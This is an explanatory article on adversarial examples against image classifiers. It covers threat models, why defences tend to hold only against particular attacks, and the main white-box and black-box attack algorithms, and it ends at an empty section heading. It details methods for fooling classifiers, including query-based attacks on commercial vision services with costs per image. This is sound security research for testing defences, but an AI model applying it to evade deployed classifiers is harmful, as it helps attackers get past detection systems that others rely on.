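# Why defences against adversarial examples tend to be attack-specific, and what a theory of machine-learning vulnerability would need to explain

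## Adversarial examples and the three ways a defence can be attack-specific

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) give the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and shifted its pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The network then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, although the original and altered pictures look the same to a person.

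Since 2013, researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples. Most stopped the attacks their designers tested them against but failed against others. To explain why, we need to state precisely what an attacker may do, which mostly requires only a few terms.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) use road signs as their running example in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, where the input is a camera image and the classes are stop signs, yield signs, speed limits and so on. The classifier's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called its parameters or weights, written as $\theta$.

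Training sets those weights using a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct class $y$ a high probability and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. A training algorithm repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss. With backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, this takes little computation.

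A classifier trained on a finite set of examples learns only an approximation of the true boundary between, say, stop signs and yield signs. Adversarial examples lie between the learned boundary and the true one.

### The attacker's problem

Some limit on the attacker is necessary. Anyone can paint a yield sign over a stop sign, and a classifier that then answers "yield" has made no mistake. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, the changes to an input that the attacker is allowed to make, and choose it so that the correct class stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as

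$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The attacker holds the network and the correct label fixed and chooses the permitted change $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible. If the loss is small even then, no permitted change fools the network on that input. The defender looks for weights $\theta$ that make this worst-case loss, averaged over the data, as low as possible.

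A neural network's loss surface has many separate peaks, so in general nobody can solve the maximisation exactly, and every practical attack searches for a good answer instead. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step along the sign of the gradient, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and stays inside $\mathcal{S}$. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that produces an error.

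The usual choice of $\mathcal{S}$ for images is a norm ball, the set of all changes whose size, by some measure, is at most $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ or maximum norm, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The $\ell_1$ norm limits the total size of the changes, so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says norm balls are practical because an altered image can keep the original's label, so researchers need not pay people to label it again. He calls the norm ball a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, and warns that real attackers will not stay inside it. Other fields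 need other sets, such as changes to a malicious program that leave it able to run.

The defender wants to know the model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define the complement, the adversarial error rate of a classifier $f$:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f;\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{r\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+r)\neq y\}\right].$$

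The bracket equals 1 if at least one change in $\mathcal{S}$ produces an error on the input and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Robust accuracy is one minus this average.

When one attack fails on an image, another may still succeed. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.6% of the test digits correctly under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out that testing shows that at least $n$ inputs cause failure, whereas a security guarantee requires showing that at most $n$ do.

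### Threat models

A claim that a model is robust means little without a description of the attacker. In *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow define a threat model as a formal set of assumptions about an attacker's capabilities and goals. For adversarial examples, it has to cover the attacker's goal, the set of allowed perturbations, the attacker's knowledge, and the limits on computation or queries.

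Attackers have different goals. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Goodfellow points out that an intruder can get past a face-recognition lock only by being mistaken for someone with access.

White-box and black-box attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" for different amounts of access, and he asks them to state which they mean. The attacker may receive class probabilities, receive only the top class, or be unable to send the model any inputs.

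A defence's success also depends on who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can train on the results and usually wins. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the defence and design an attack around it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In 2018 Goodfellow described this second case as extremely difficult for the defender and named it as the main reason the problem of adversarial examples was still unsolved.

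### How researchers found the problem

Researchers studied the security of learned classifiers before deep networks became popular. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied linear spam filters and showed that a limited number of well-chosen changes could get a spam email past them.

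*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first published in 2013, presented the first gradient-based attack of this kind. Its main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting how often each of about 100 structural keywords appears. Removing a keyword tends to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the perturbation set contained only additions. Against a linear support vector machine, which compares a weighted sum of the counts with a threshold, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade detection. In a second test, the attacker had no access to the detector's weights or training data, only to its verdicts on 100 files. The attacker trained a substitute on those verdicts, attacked the substitute, and did only slightly worse.

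Neural networks looked much safer in the same experiment, but Biggio and colleagues found that this was because the attack's search was poor. Far from the decision boundary, the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. When they added a term that pulled the search towards regions where harmless files are common, the attack succeeded considerably more often. Designers of later defences repeatedly made the same mistake of treating a failed search as evidence of security.

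*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, late 2013) reported the weakness in deep image classifiers and introduced the term "adversarial examples". The changes to a photograph could be too small for a person to see. The same altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or networks trained on different data, a tendency now called transferability. Goodfellow, a co-author, treats this work and that of Biggio and colleagues as concurrent discoveries. He adds that few people were interested in contrived mistakes until about 2013 because image classifiers still made so many ordinary ones.

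The meaning of the term has since widened. Goodfellow, who says he coined it, no longer requires the change to be small or the attacker to start from a natural input. He also doesn't require the attack to succeed, because if he did, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the narrower definition, in which an adversarial example is a natural-looking input that results from a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one.

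### Whack-a-mole

In December 2016 Papernot and Goodfellow wrote that they knew many ways of attacking machine-learning models and very few ways of defending them, and hoped this would change within a year. In their 2017 follow-up, *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, they judged that most of the defences proposed by then hardly worked, and that the ones that did work were not "adaptive". They compared the situation to a game of whack-a-mole, in which defences "close some vulnerabilities, but leave others open".

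An "adaptive" defence here is, roughly, one that still protects the model when the attacker changes method. (An adaptive attack, in the usage that later became standard, is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.) Goodfellow and Papernot gave two examples of defences that fell short of this. Training a model on one-step adversarial examples usually made it resist new examples of the same kind, but not slower, iterative attacks. Removing the gradient meant that an attacker could not tell how to change an input, but the model still misclassified the same inputs. An attacker could then train a smooth substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting examples against the original. Goodfellow and Papernot suggested differential privacy as a model for an adaptive defence, because this technique for protecting personal data offers a guarantee that holds whatever the adversary knows.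 They attributed part of the difficulty of building such a defence to the lack of theory about the attacker's optimisation problem.

### Three senses of "attack-specific"

The two illustrations describe different failures. In the one-step case, the attacker searches harder on the same model, while in the other, the attacker uses another model's gradients instead of the target's. In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow graded defences more finely by how far they generalised. Some had no effect on an adaptive attacker, some did not generalise over attack algorithms, and the best available did not generalise over threat models. Sorting defences by what the attacker must change to win gives a similar division into three senses of "attack-specific".

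A defence may hold only against one search method, so that a better search finds errors the old one missed, even with the same perturbation set and attacker access. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training with large perturbations gave no robustness against PGD. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the cause to the training objective. Its value is low if there are no harmful perturbations near the training images, but it is just as low if the loss surface curves so sharply around each image that a single gradient step misses them. Training can therefore reach a low value without removing the harmful perturbations.

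A defence may instead work against only one perturbation set, for example small changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few. Tramèr and Boneh built a simple task that shows how this can happen. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands small changes to every feature, but a large change to the strong one defeats it. A classifier that adds up the weak features withstands a large change to one of them, but a tiny shift in all of them at once reverses its answer. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for suitable limits on the size of the changes, every classifier on this task has an error rate of at least one half, averaged over the two kinds of change, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The defence fails because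 the features that resist one kind of change are vulnerable to the other, not because the attacker searches better. They add that their data are much simpler than real images, so the result does not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

In the third sense, a defence works only against attackers with limited knowledge. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network three times with seven steps of PGD and the same perturbation set, varying only the source of the gradients. Accuracy was 86.0% when the gradients came from a copy trained in the ordinary way, 64.2% when they came from a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 50.0% when they came from the network itself. An attacker without the target's gradients has to use those of a substitute, and the attack is less effective the less the substitute resembles the target. Tramèr and colleagues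 designed their defence for black-box attackers, training networks on examples transferred from other models. One of these networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to its weights. According to Mądry and colleagues, however, a white-box PGD attack reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained in this way.

Dependence on the search method and dependence on limited knowledge are easy to confuse, because hidden gradients look like missing knowledge. Comparing white-box attacks with transferred ones helps to separate the two. A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and use a transferred example, so full access should never make an attacker less successful. Tramèr and colleagues tested an image classifier that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped to train on one-step adversarial examples. A one-step white-box attack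 caused errors on 26.6% of inputs, while the same attack transferred from an undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. The white-box attack used more information about the classifier but caused fewer errors, so the problem was its search method.

Removing one kind of dependence on the attack can leave another in place. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the output. The proof holds for every search method, including those not yet invented, and even when the attacker knows every weight. It does not apply to perturbations outside the stated set, and Goodfellow noted in 2018 that every existing certificate applied to one particular norm ball.

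## How attacks search for a model's errors

An attack approximately solves the attacker's problem of finding a permitted change to the input that makes the loss large. Today's white-box attacks descend from a handful of algorithms published between 2013 and 2020, which differ mainly in how they search for the change and which function they try to increase.

Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the distance from the original image and the loss for a chosen wrong class. They repeated the search with different weightings until they found the closest error. This worked reliably but took too much computation to repeat for every image in a training set.

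### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a single gradient computation. The fast gradient sign method sets

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the full budget $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixels. For logistic regression, where the loss depends on the input only through a weighted sum, the step is exactly the change in the $\ell_\infty$ ball that raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after an FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

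A worked example shows why so small a change per pixel can do so much. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a classifier computes a linear score $w^\top x + b$ and answers "cat" when the score is positive, and suppose every weight has magnitude 0.05. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker who wants to raise the score increases the inputs with positive weights and decreases the others. All 3,072 contributions then have the same sign and add up:

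$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.8.$$

If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is

$$\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.09.$$

For an image with a score of −2, random noise would have to shift the score by more than 20 standard deviations to cause an error, yet one gradient step raises it well above zero. The gradient step's shift is larger than a typical random shift by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 here, so the ratio grows with the size of the image.

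Resistance to random noise is almost no evidence of resistance to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with $\pm\epsilon$ added at random to each pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

### Many steps: PGD

A deep network's loss is not linear across the whole perturbation set. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are considerably more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide to the loss after a full-sized step.

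The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. As Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) recount in *Fast is better than free*, Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016, and later work added random restarts. The result is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

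The search begins at a random point in the perturbation set. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient at the current point $x^t$ and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the nearest permitted point, which for an $\ell_\infty$ ball means clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker may restart from another random point, and the attack succeeds if any run does.

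The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. Both attacks searched the same perturbation set, so about ten points of the network's apparent robustness under FGSM came from FGSM missing errors that PGD found.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether restarts lead to very different results. For individual images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The search ended at many peaks that were far apart but had nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist. They tested networks with ordinary training and networks trained on PGD examples, and the conjecture has held up much better on those than on networks with other defences.

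### The smallest change: Carlini and Wagner

A year before PGD, Carlini and Wagner (2016) published an attack that addresses a different weakness of the early methods. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* they do not fix a budget. They choose a wrong class $t$ and look for the smallest change that produces it. The version for the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures ordinary Euclidean distance, minimises

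$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

$Z$ stands for the logits, the raw class scores that softmax converts into probabilities. With $\kappa$ at zero, $f$ is positive while another class has a higher logit than the target class $t$, and falls to zero once $t$ matches the highest logit. After that, the attack minimises only the distance. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack seek a more confident error. Binary search finds a small constant $c$ for which the attack still succeeds. Writing each pixel as a rescaled hyperbolic tangent keeps the values in the valid range without clipping, and using several random starting points reduces the risk of a poor local minimum.

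The overall form resembles that of Szegedy and colleagues. The important difference is the function $f$. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found a threefold difference between the best and the worst in the size of the change needed. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one that earlier attacks had used. Its gradient explains the problem:

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x Z_i.$$

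When the network gives the correct class $y$ a probability close to 1, the factor $p_y - 1$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so every term of the gradient is too. In 32-bit arithmetic the gradient can round to zero, which leaves FGSM and PGD with no direction to follow. The gradient of a difference between logits doesn't contain these factors, so it doesn't shrink in this way.

Defensive distillation, a retraining method, appeared to work because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that those attacks failed because distillation made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, which pushed the probabilities to 0 and 1. Their own attacks succeeded on every image they tried against distilled networks, but typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier attacks.

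The Carlini-Wagner loss does not strengthen every attack. When Mądry and colleagues used it in PGD against their CIFAR-10 network, the network's accuracy was 46.8%, slightly higher than with cross-entropy.

### Removing the settings: AutoAttack

The tester must choose PGD's step size, number of steps and loss, and a bad choice makes a network look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack to remove these choices. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

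Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack are versions of Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size. It starts with steps of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and adds some of the previous movement to each new step. At scheduled checkpoints, the first after 22% of the steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. This lets it explore widely at first and refine later. The user chooses only the total number of steps.

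The two versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{Z_{\text{rival}} - Z_y}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. The Carlini-Wagner loss shrinks or grows if a network multiplies all its logits by a constant, although its answers stay the same. In the ratio the constant cancels. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

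The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Croce and Hein compared the attacks on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. The best fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with the new loss. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%.

The third attack is the fast adaptive boundary attack, or FAB, which Croce and Hein (2019) had introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, it looks for the smallest change. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class $c$ and each rival class $l$ by a flat surface, whose distance from the current point is

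$$\frac{|Z_l - Z_c|}{\|\nabla Z_l - \nabla Z_c\|_q},$$

where $q$ is the norm paired with the one that measures the change. FAB picks the nearest surface and finds the closest points on it to the current image and to the original. It moves to a weighted average of those two points, with a slight overshoot. If the network now gives a wrong answer, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there, so successive errors tend to lie closer to the original image. Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it has no effect on the search, and there is no step size to tune. Because FAB measures a distance for each image, a single run also gives an accuracy for every possible budget.

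The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

Croce and Hein also measured how far each attack fell short of the best attack on the same network. The largest gap was under 12 percentage points for Auto-PGD with the logit ratio, compared with 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. A CIFAR-10 classifier by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% under Auto-PGD with the logit ratio. On a network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB caused no new errors, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the full ensemble of attacks lowered accuracy only from the published 47.04% to 44.04%.

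### Which attacks remain standard

FGSM is now used mostly as a baseline that needs little compute and as a component of fast training methods. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the quick option and the Carlini-Wagner attack as the stronger benchmark that needs more compute. PGD is still routinely used. For example, Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a small study of clothing images, measures robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts.

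*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison of 102 attacks on nine networks, with equal limits on computation. The four strongest were Auto-PGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. The score measures how closely an attack matches the best result that any of the tested attacks achieved, so even a perfect score would not show that an attack finds every error. Implementations of the same attack also scored very differently. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one public library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

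### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack tries only a few of the permitted changes to each input, so the model's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. The two are equal only if the attack finds an error on every input where a permitted change can cause one.

No practical attack is guaranteed to find the smallest harmful change. In their paper on the FAB attack, Croce and Hein note that this problem is non-convex, so a search can stop at a change that is smaller than any nearby alternative but not the smallest overall. The problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Exact methods exist for some kinds of network, but they require too much computation for large ones.

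Running a search for longer does not always help. When Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, the loss levelled off below what Auto-PGD reached. Durgule inferred that 20 steps were enough because the loss had stopped rising, but this result makes that inference weak.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues had trained so that its robustness could be verified. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, and its verified minimum was 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one point. Most networks have no such lower bound, so an upper bound may be far above the true value. The figure of 89.48% for Pang and colleagues' classifier was a valid upper bound, but the classifier's robust accuracy was zero.

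### A one-step defence against a many-step search

Wong and colleagues show how much a defence can depend on the search method. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples with a budget of 8/255, then attacked them at the same budget using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
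| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Training with a one-step attack can evidently work, since a random start was enough to recover most of the robustness that seven-step training gives. Wong and colleagues attribute the two total failures to overfitting to a restricted set of perturbations. A full step from the original image changes every pixel by exactly +8/255 or −8/255, so the network trains only on the corners of the perturbation set. A step of 16/255 from a random start has the same effect, because it moves every pixel to or past the limit, and clipping then returns any that passed it to the limit. With a step of 8/255 from a random start, about half the pixels stop short of the limit, so the network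 also trains on points away from the corners.

The failure can happen suddenly, a pattern Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a network trained on FGSM examples lost its accuracy under ten-step PGD at around the thirteenth pass through the data, while its accuracy under FGSM rose. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same pattern at around pass 30 for FGSM training and around pass 180 for the FAST-FGSM variant, while a network trained on seven-step PGD remained stable. A designer tracking only FGSM accuracy would have seen the defence improve just as it stopped working against PGD's longer search.

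## How attacks came to need less knowledge of the target

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use backpropagation to work out how to change an image, so the attacker needs the network's weights. Companies that sell access to a classifier rarely publish the weights. A customer can submit an image and may get back a probability for every class, scores for a few classes or a single label. Researchers have built attacks for each of these cases, and some that need no output from the classifier. An attacker who knows less usually needs more queries or succeeds less often.

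### Output scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replaced backpropagation with measurement. The attacker sends two copies of the image, one with a single pixel value slightly raised and one with it slightly lowered, and estimates the slope from the difference between the two outputs:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001.$$

Here $e_i$ is a change of one unit to only the $i$-th number in the image. For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, $f$ is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable wrong class, and the attack succeeds once $f$ falls below zero. With softmax outputs, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the attacker can compute the function that Carlini and Wagner preferred without seeing the logits.

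Suppose a network gives a picture the probabilities 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", so that $f = \ln(0.7/0.2) \approx 1.25$. Raising one pixel value by 0.0001 changes the probabilities to 0.70002 and 0.19998, and lowering it by the same amount changes them to 0.69998 and 0.20002. The estimated slope is

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\ln\frac{0.70002}{0.19998} - \ln\frac{0.69998}{0.20002}}{0.0002} \approx \frac{1.252892 - 1.252634}{0.0002} \approx 1.29.$$

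The slope is positive, so the attacker should lower this value. If the slope stayed the same over a full budget of 8/255, the change would reduce $f$ by about 0.04, and changing about thirty equally sensitive values would be enough to switch the label from cat to dog. The measurement is fragile, because a service that rounded its probabilities to two decimal places would return 0.70 and 0.20 both times, and the attacker would need a larger $h$ to see any difference.

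The main obstacle to estimating gradients from queries is the number of queries needed. The Inception-v3 network takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers, and a full gradient needs two queries for each number, or 536,406. At ten milliseconds each, that takes about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work by estimating and updating only 128 values at a time. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarged it to the size of the image, and moved to a finer pattern when progress stalled. They report that the attack was about as effective as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, though slower. A successor, *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), reduced the average number of queries by at least another 93%.

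Measuring slopes along random directions is cheaper than measuring them pixel by pixel. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add faint random noise $\sigma u$ to the whole image, subtract the same noise from a second copy, and query both. They repeat this for $m$ random draws and compute

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{P(x + \sigma u_j) - P(x - \sigma u_j)}{2\sigma}\, u_j,$$

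where $P$ is the probability of the class that the attacker wants. Each fraction approximates the slope along one random direction. If raising the image along $u_j$ makes the wanted class more likely, the sum moves towards $u_j$, and otherwise it moves away. For small $\sigma$, the average approaches the true gradient as the number of draws grows.

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries for each estimate of 268,203 slopes, so each estimate was very rough. This is enough for PGD, which needs only a direction in which the probability tends to rise. The attack made an Inception-v3 network choose a randomly selected wrong class for 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 PGD steps. They estimate that their method needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but acknowledge that they did not compare it directly with ZOO,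 which measures the size of a change differently.

Random search needs no gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the model, and keeps the change if the score moves the right way. Square Attack (2020), the random search in AutoAttack, changes the pixels in square patches of the image by the maximum the budget allows. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), ready-made search heuristics used more queries than gradient estimation, but several purpose-built searches did significantly better. Random search also suits inputs that have no useful gradient. Ilyas and colleagues describe a 2016 attack by Xu and colleagues that used a genetic algorithm to alter a malicious PDF file until a detector no longer flagged it, while keeping its malicious behaviour.

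A defence that works by making gradients useless does not protect against a search that doesn't use them. This probably explains why, on Xiao and colleagues' network, Square Attack found so many errors that the gradient-based FAB attack missed.

### Labels alone

Some services return only the top class and its score, so an attacker who wants the answer "dog" can't see the probability of "dog" until it ranks first. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting from a photograph of a dog and working back towards the original picture. The attack blends in as much of the original as it can without losing the label "dog", then uses estimated gradients to make "dog" more probable, which allows more blending. It repeats these steps until the image is within the permitted distance of the original.

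If the service returns only a label and no score, most small changes to the image have no visible effect. Ilyas and colleagues make up for the missing score by querying 50 copies of the image with slight random noise and counting how many keep the label "dog". Nearly all of them do when the image is far from the decision boundary, and the share falls as it gets closer, so the attack can use that share in place of a probability.

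The table gives their results on the Inception-v3 network, with every pixel value changed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

The last row is based on 100 images and the others on 1,000. Each surrogate score takes 50 queries, which accounts for almost all of the 54-fold increase between the last two rows. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai, a company with a commercial image classifier, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the three attacks would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 per image, so hiding the scores made this attack expensive but did not correct the network's errors.

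The method with partial scores also worked on a commercial product, Google Cloud Vision. The service returned a list of labels that varied in length, with scores that did not behave like probabilities, and Google did not publish the full set of classes. Ilyas and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog until it looked like a picture of skiers, but Google's classifier still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the limit in their main experiments. They showed this for only one picture, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often.

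Later label-only attacks made better use of the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, also starts from an image the model already misclassifies. It then takes a random walk along the boundary, keeping steps that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. HopSkipJump (2020) estimates which direction to step instead of walking randomly. It first moves to a point on the boundary, where some small random changes preserve the error and others undo it. The average of the changes that preserve the error, minus the average of those that undo it, points into the region of wrong answers. The attack steps that way, then moves back towards the original until it reaches the boundary again. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* reports that treating the label-only problem as optimisation took significantly fewer queries than the random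 walk.

### Few queries or none

An attacker who uses a substitute model can do most of the work on their own computer. Biggio and colleagues used substitutes against a PDF detector in 2013. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues trained substitutes on labels obtained from the target and used them to attack classifiers hosted by Google, Amazon and MetaMind. Ilyas and colleagues note that these attacks even evaded some defences.

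Those attacks on commercial services were narrower than they sound. The Google service trained a classifier on the customer's own data, and Papernot and colleagues had supplied small datasets such as MNIST. They also counted any wrong answer as a success. Chen and colleagues judged that the method worked only for small networks and would hardly scale to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A close enough substitute is harder to train when the target model is large.

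In what Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting, an attacker can't query the target at all and has to rely on transferability. In 2017 Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai's image classifier this way, without knowing its architecture or training data. They built each example to fool several ImageNet networks at once, because they expected an error common to all of them to be more likely in another network too. Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of the targeted examples, which aimed for a particular wrong answer, had the intended effect on Clarifai, compared with success rates above 90% for their own attacks, which query the target many times. Part of the difference is that targeted examples transfer less readily than examples that aim for any wrong answer. To improve transfer, Carlini and Wagner recommended a large $\kappa$, which makes the substitute model misclassify the example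 with more confidence.

With a universal perturbation, an attacker needs to know less about the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single pattern, computed from a set of images and added to each one, could make a network misclassify most of the photographs. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that attacks can transfer between images as well as between models. The attacker does the computationally demanding search once, and can then attack each picture by adding the same list of numbers, without computing a gradient or querying the model.

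### Transfer between defended models

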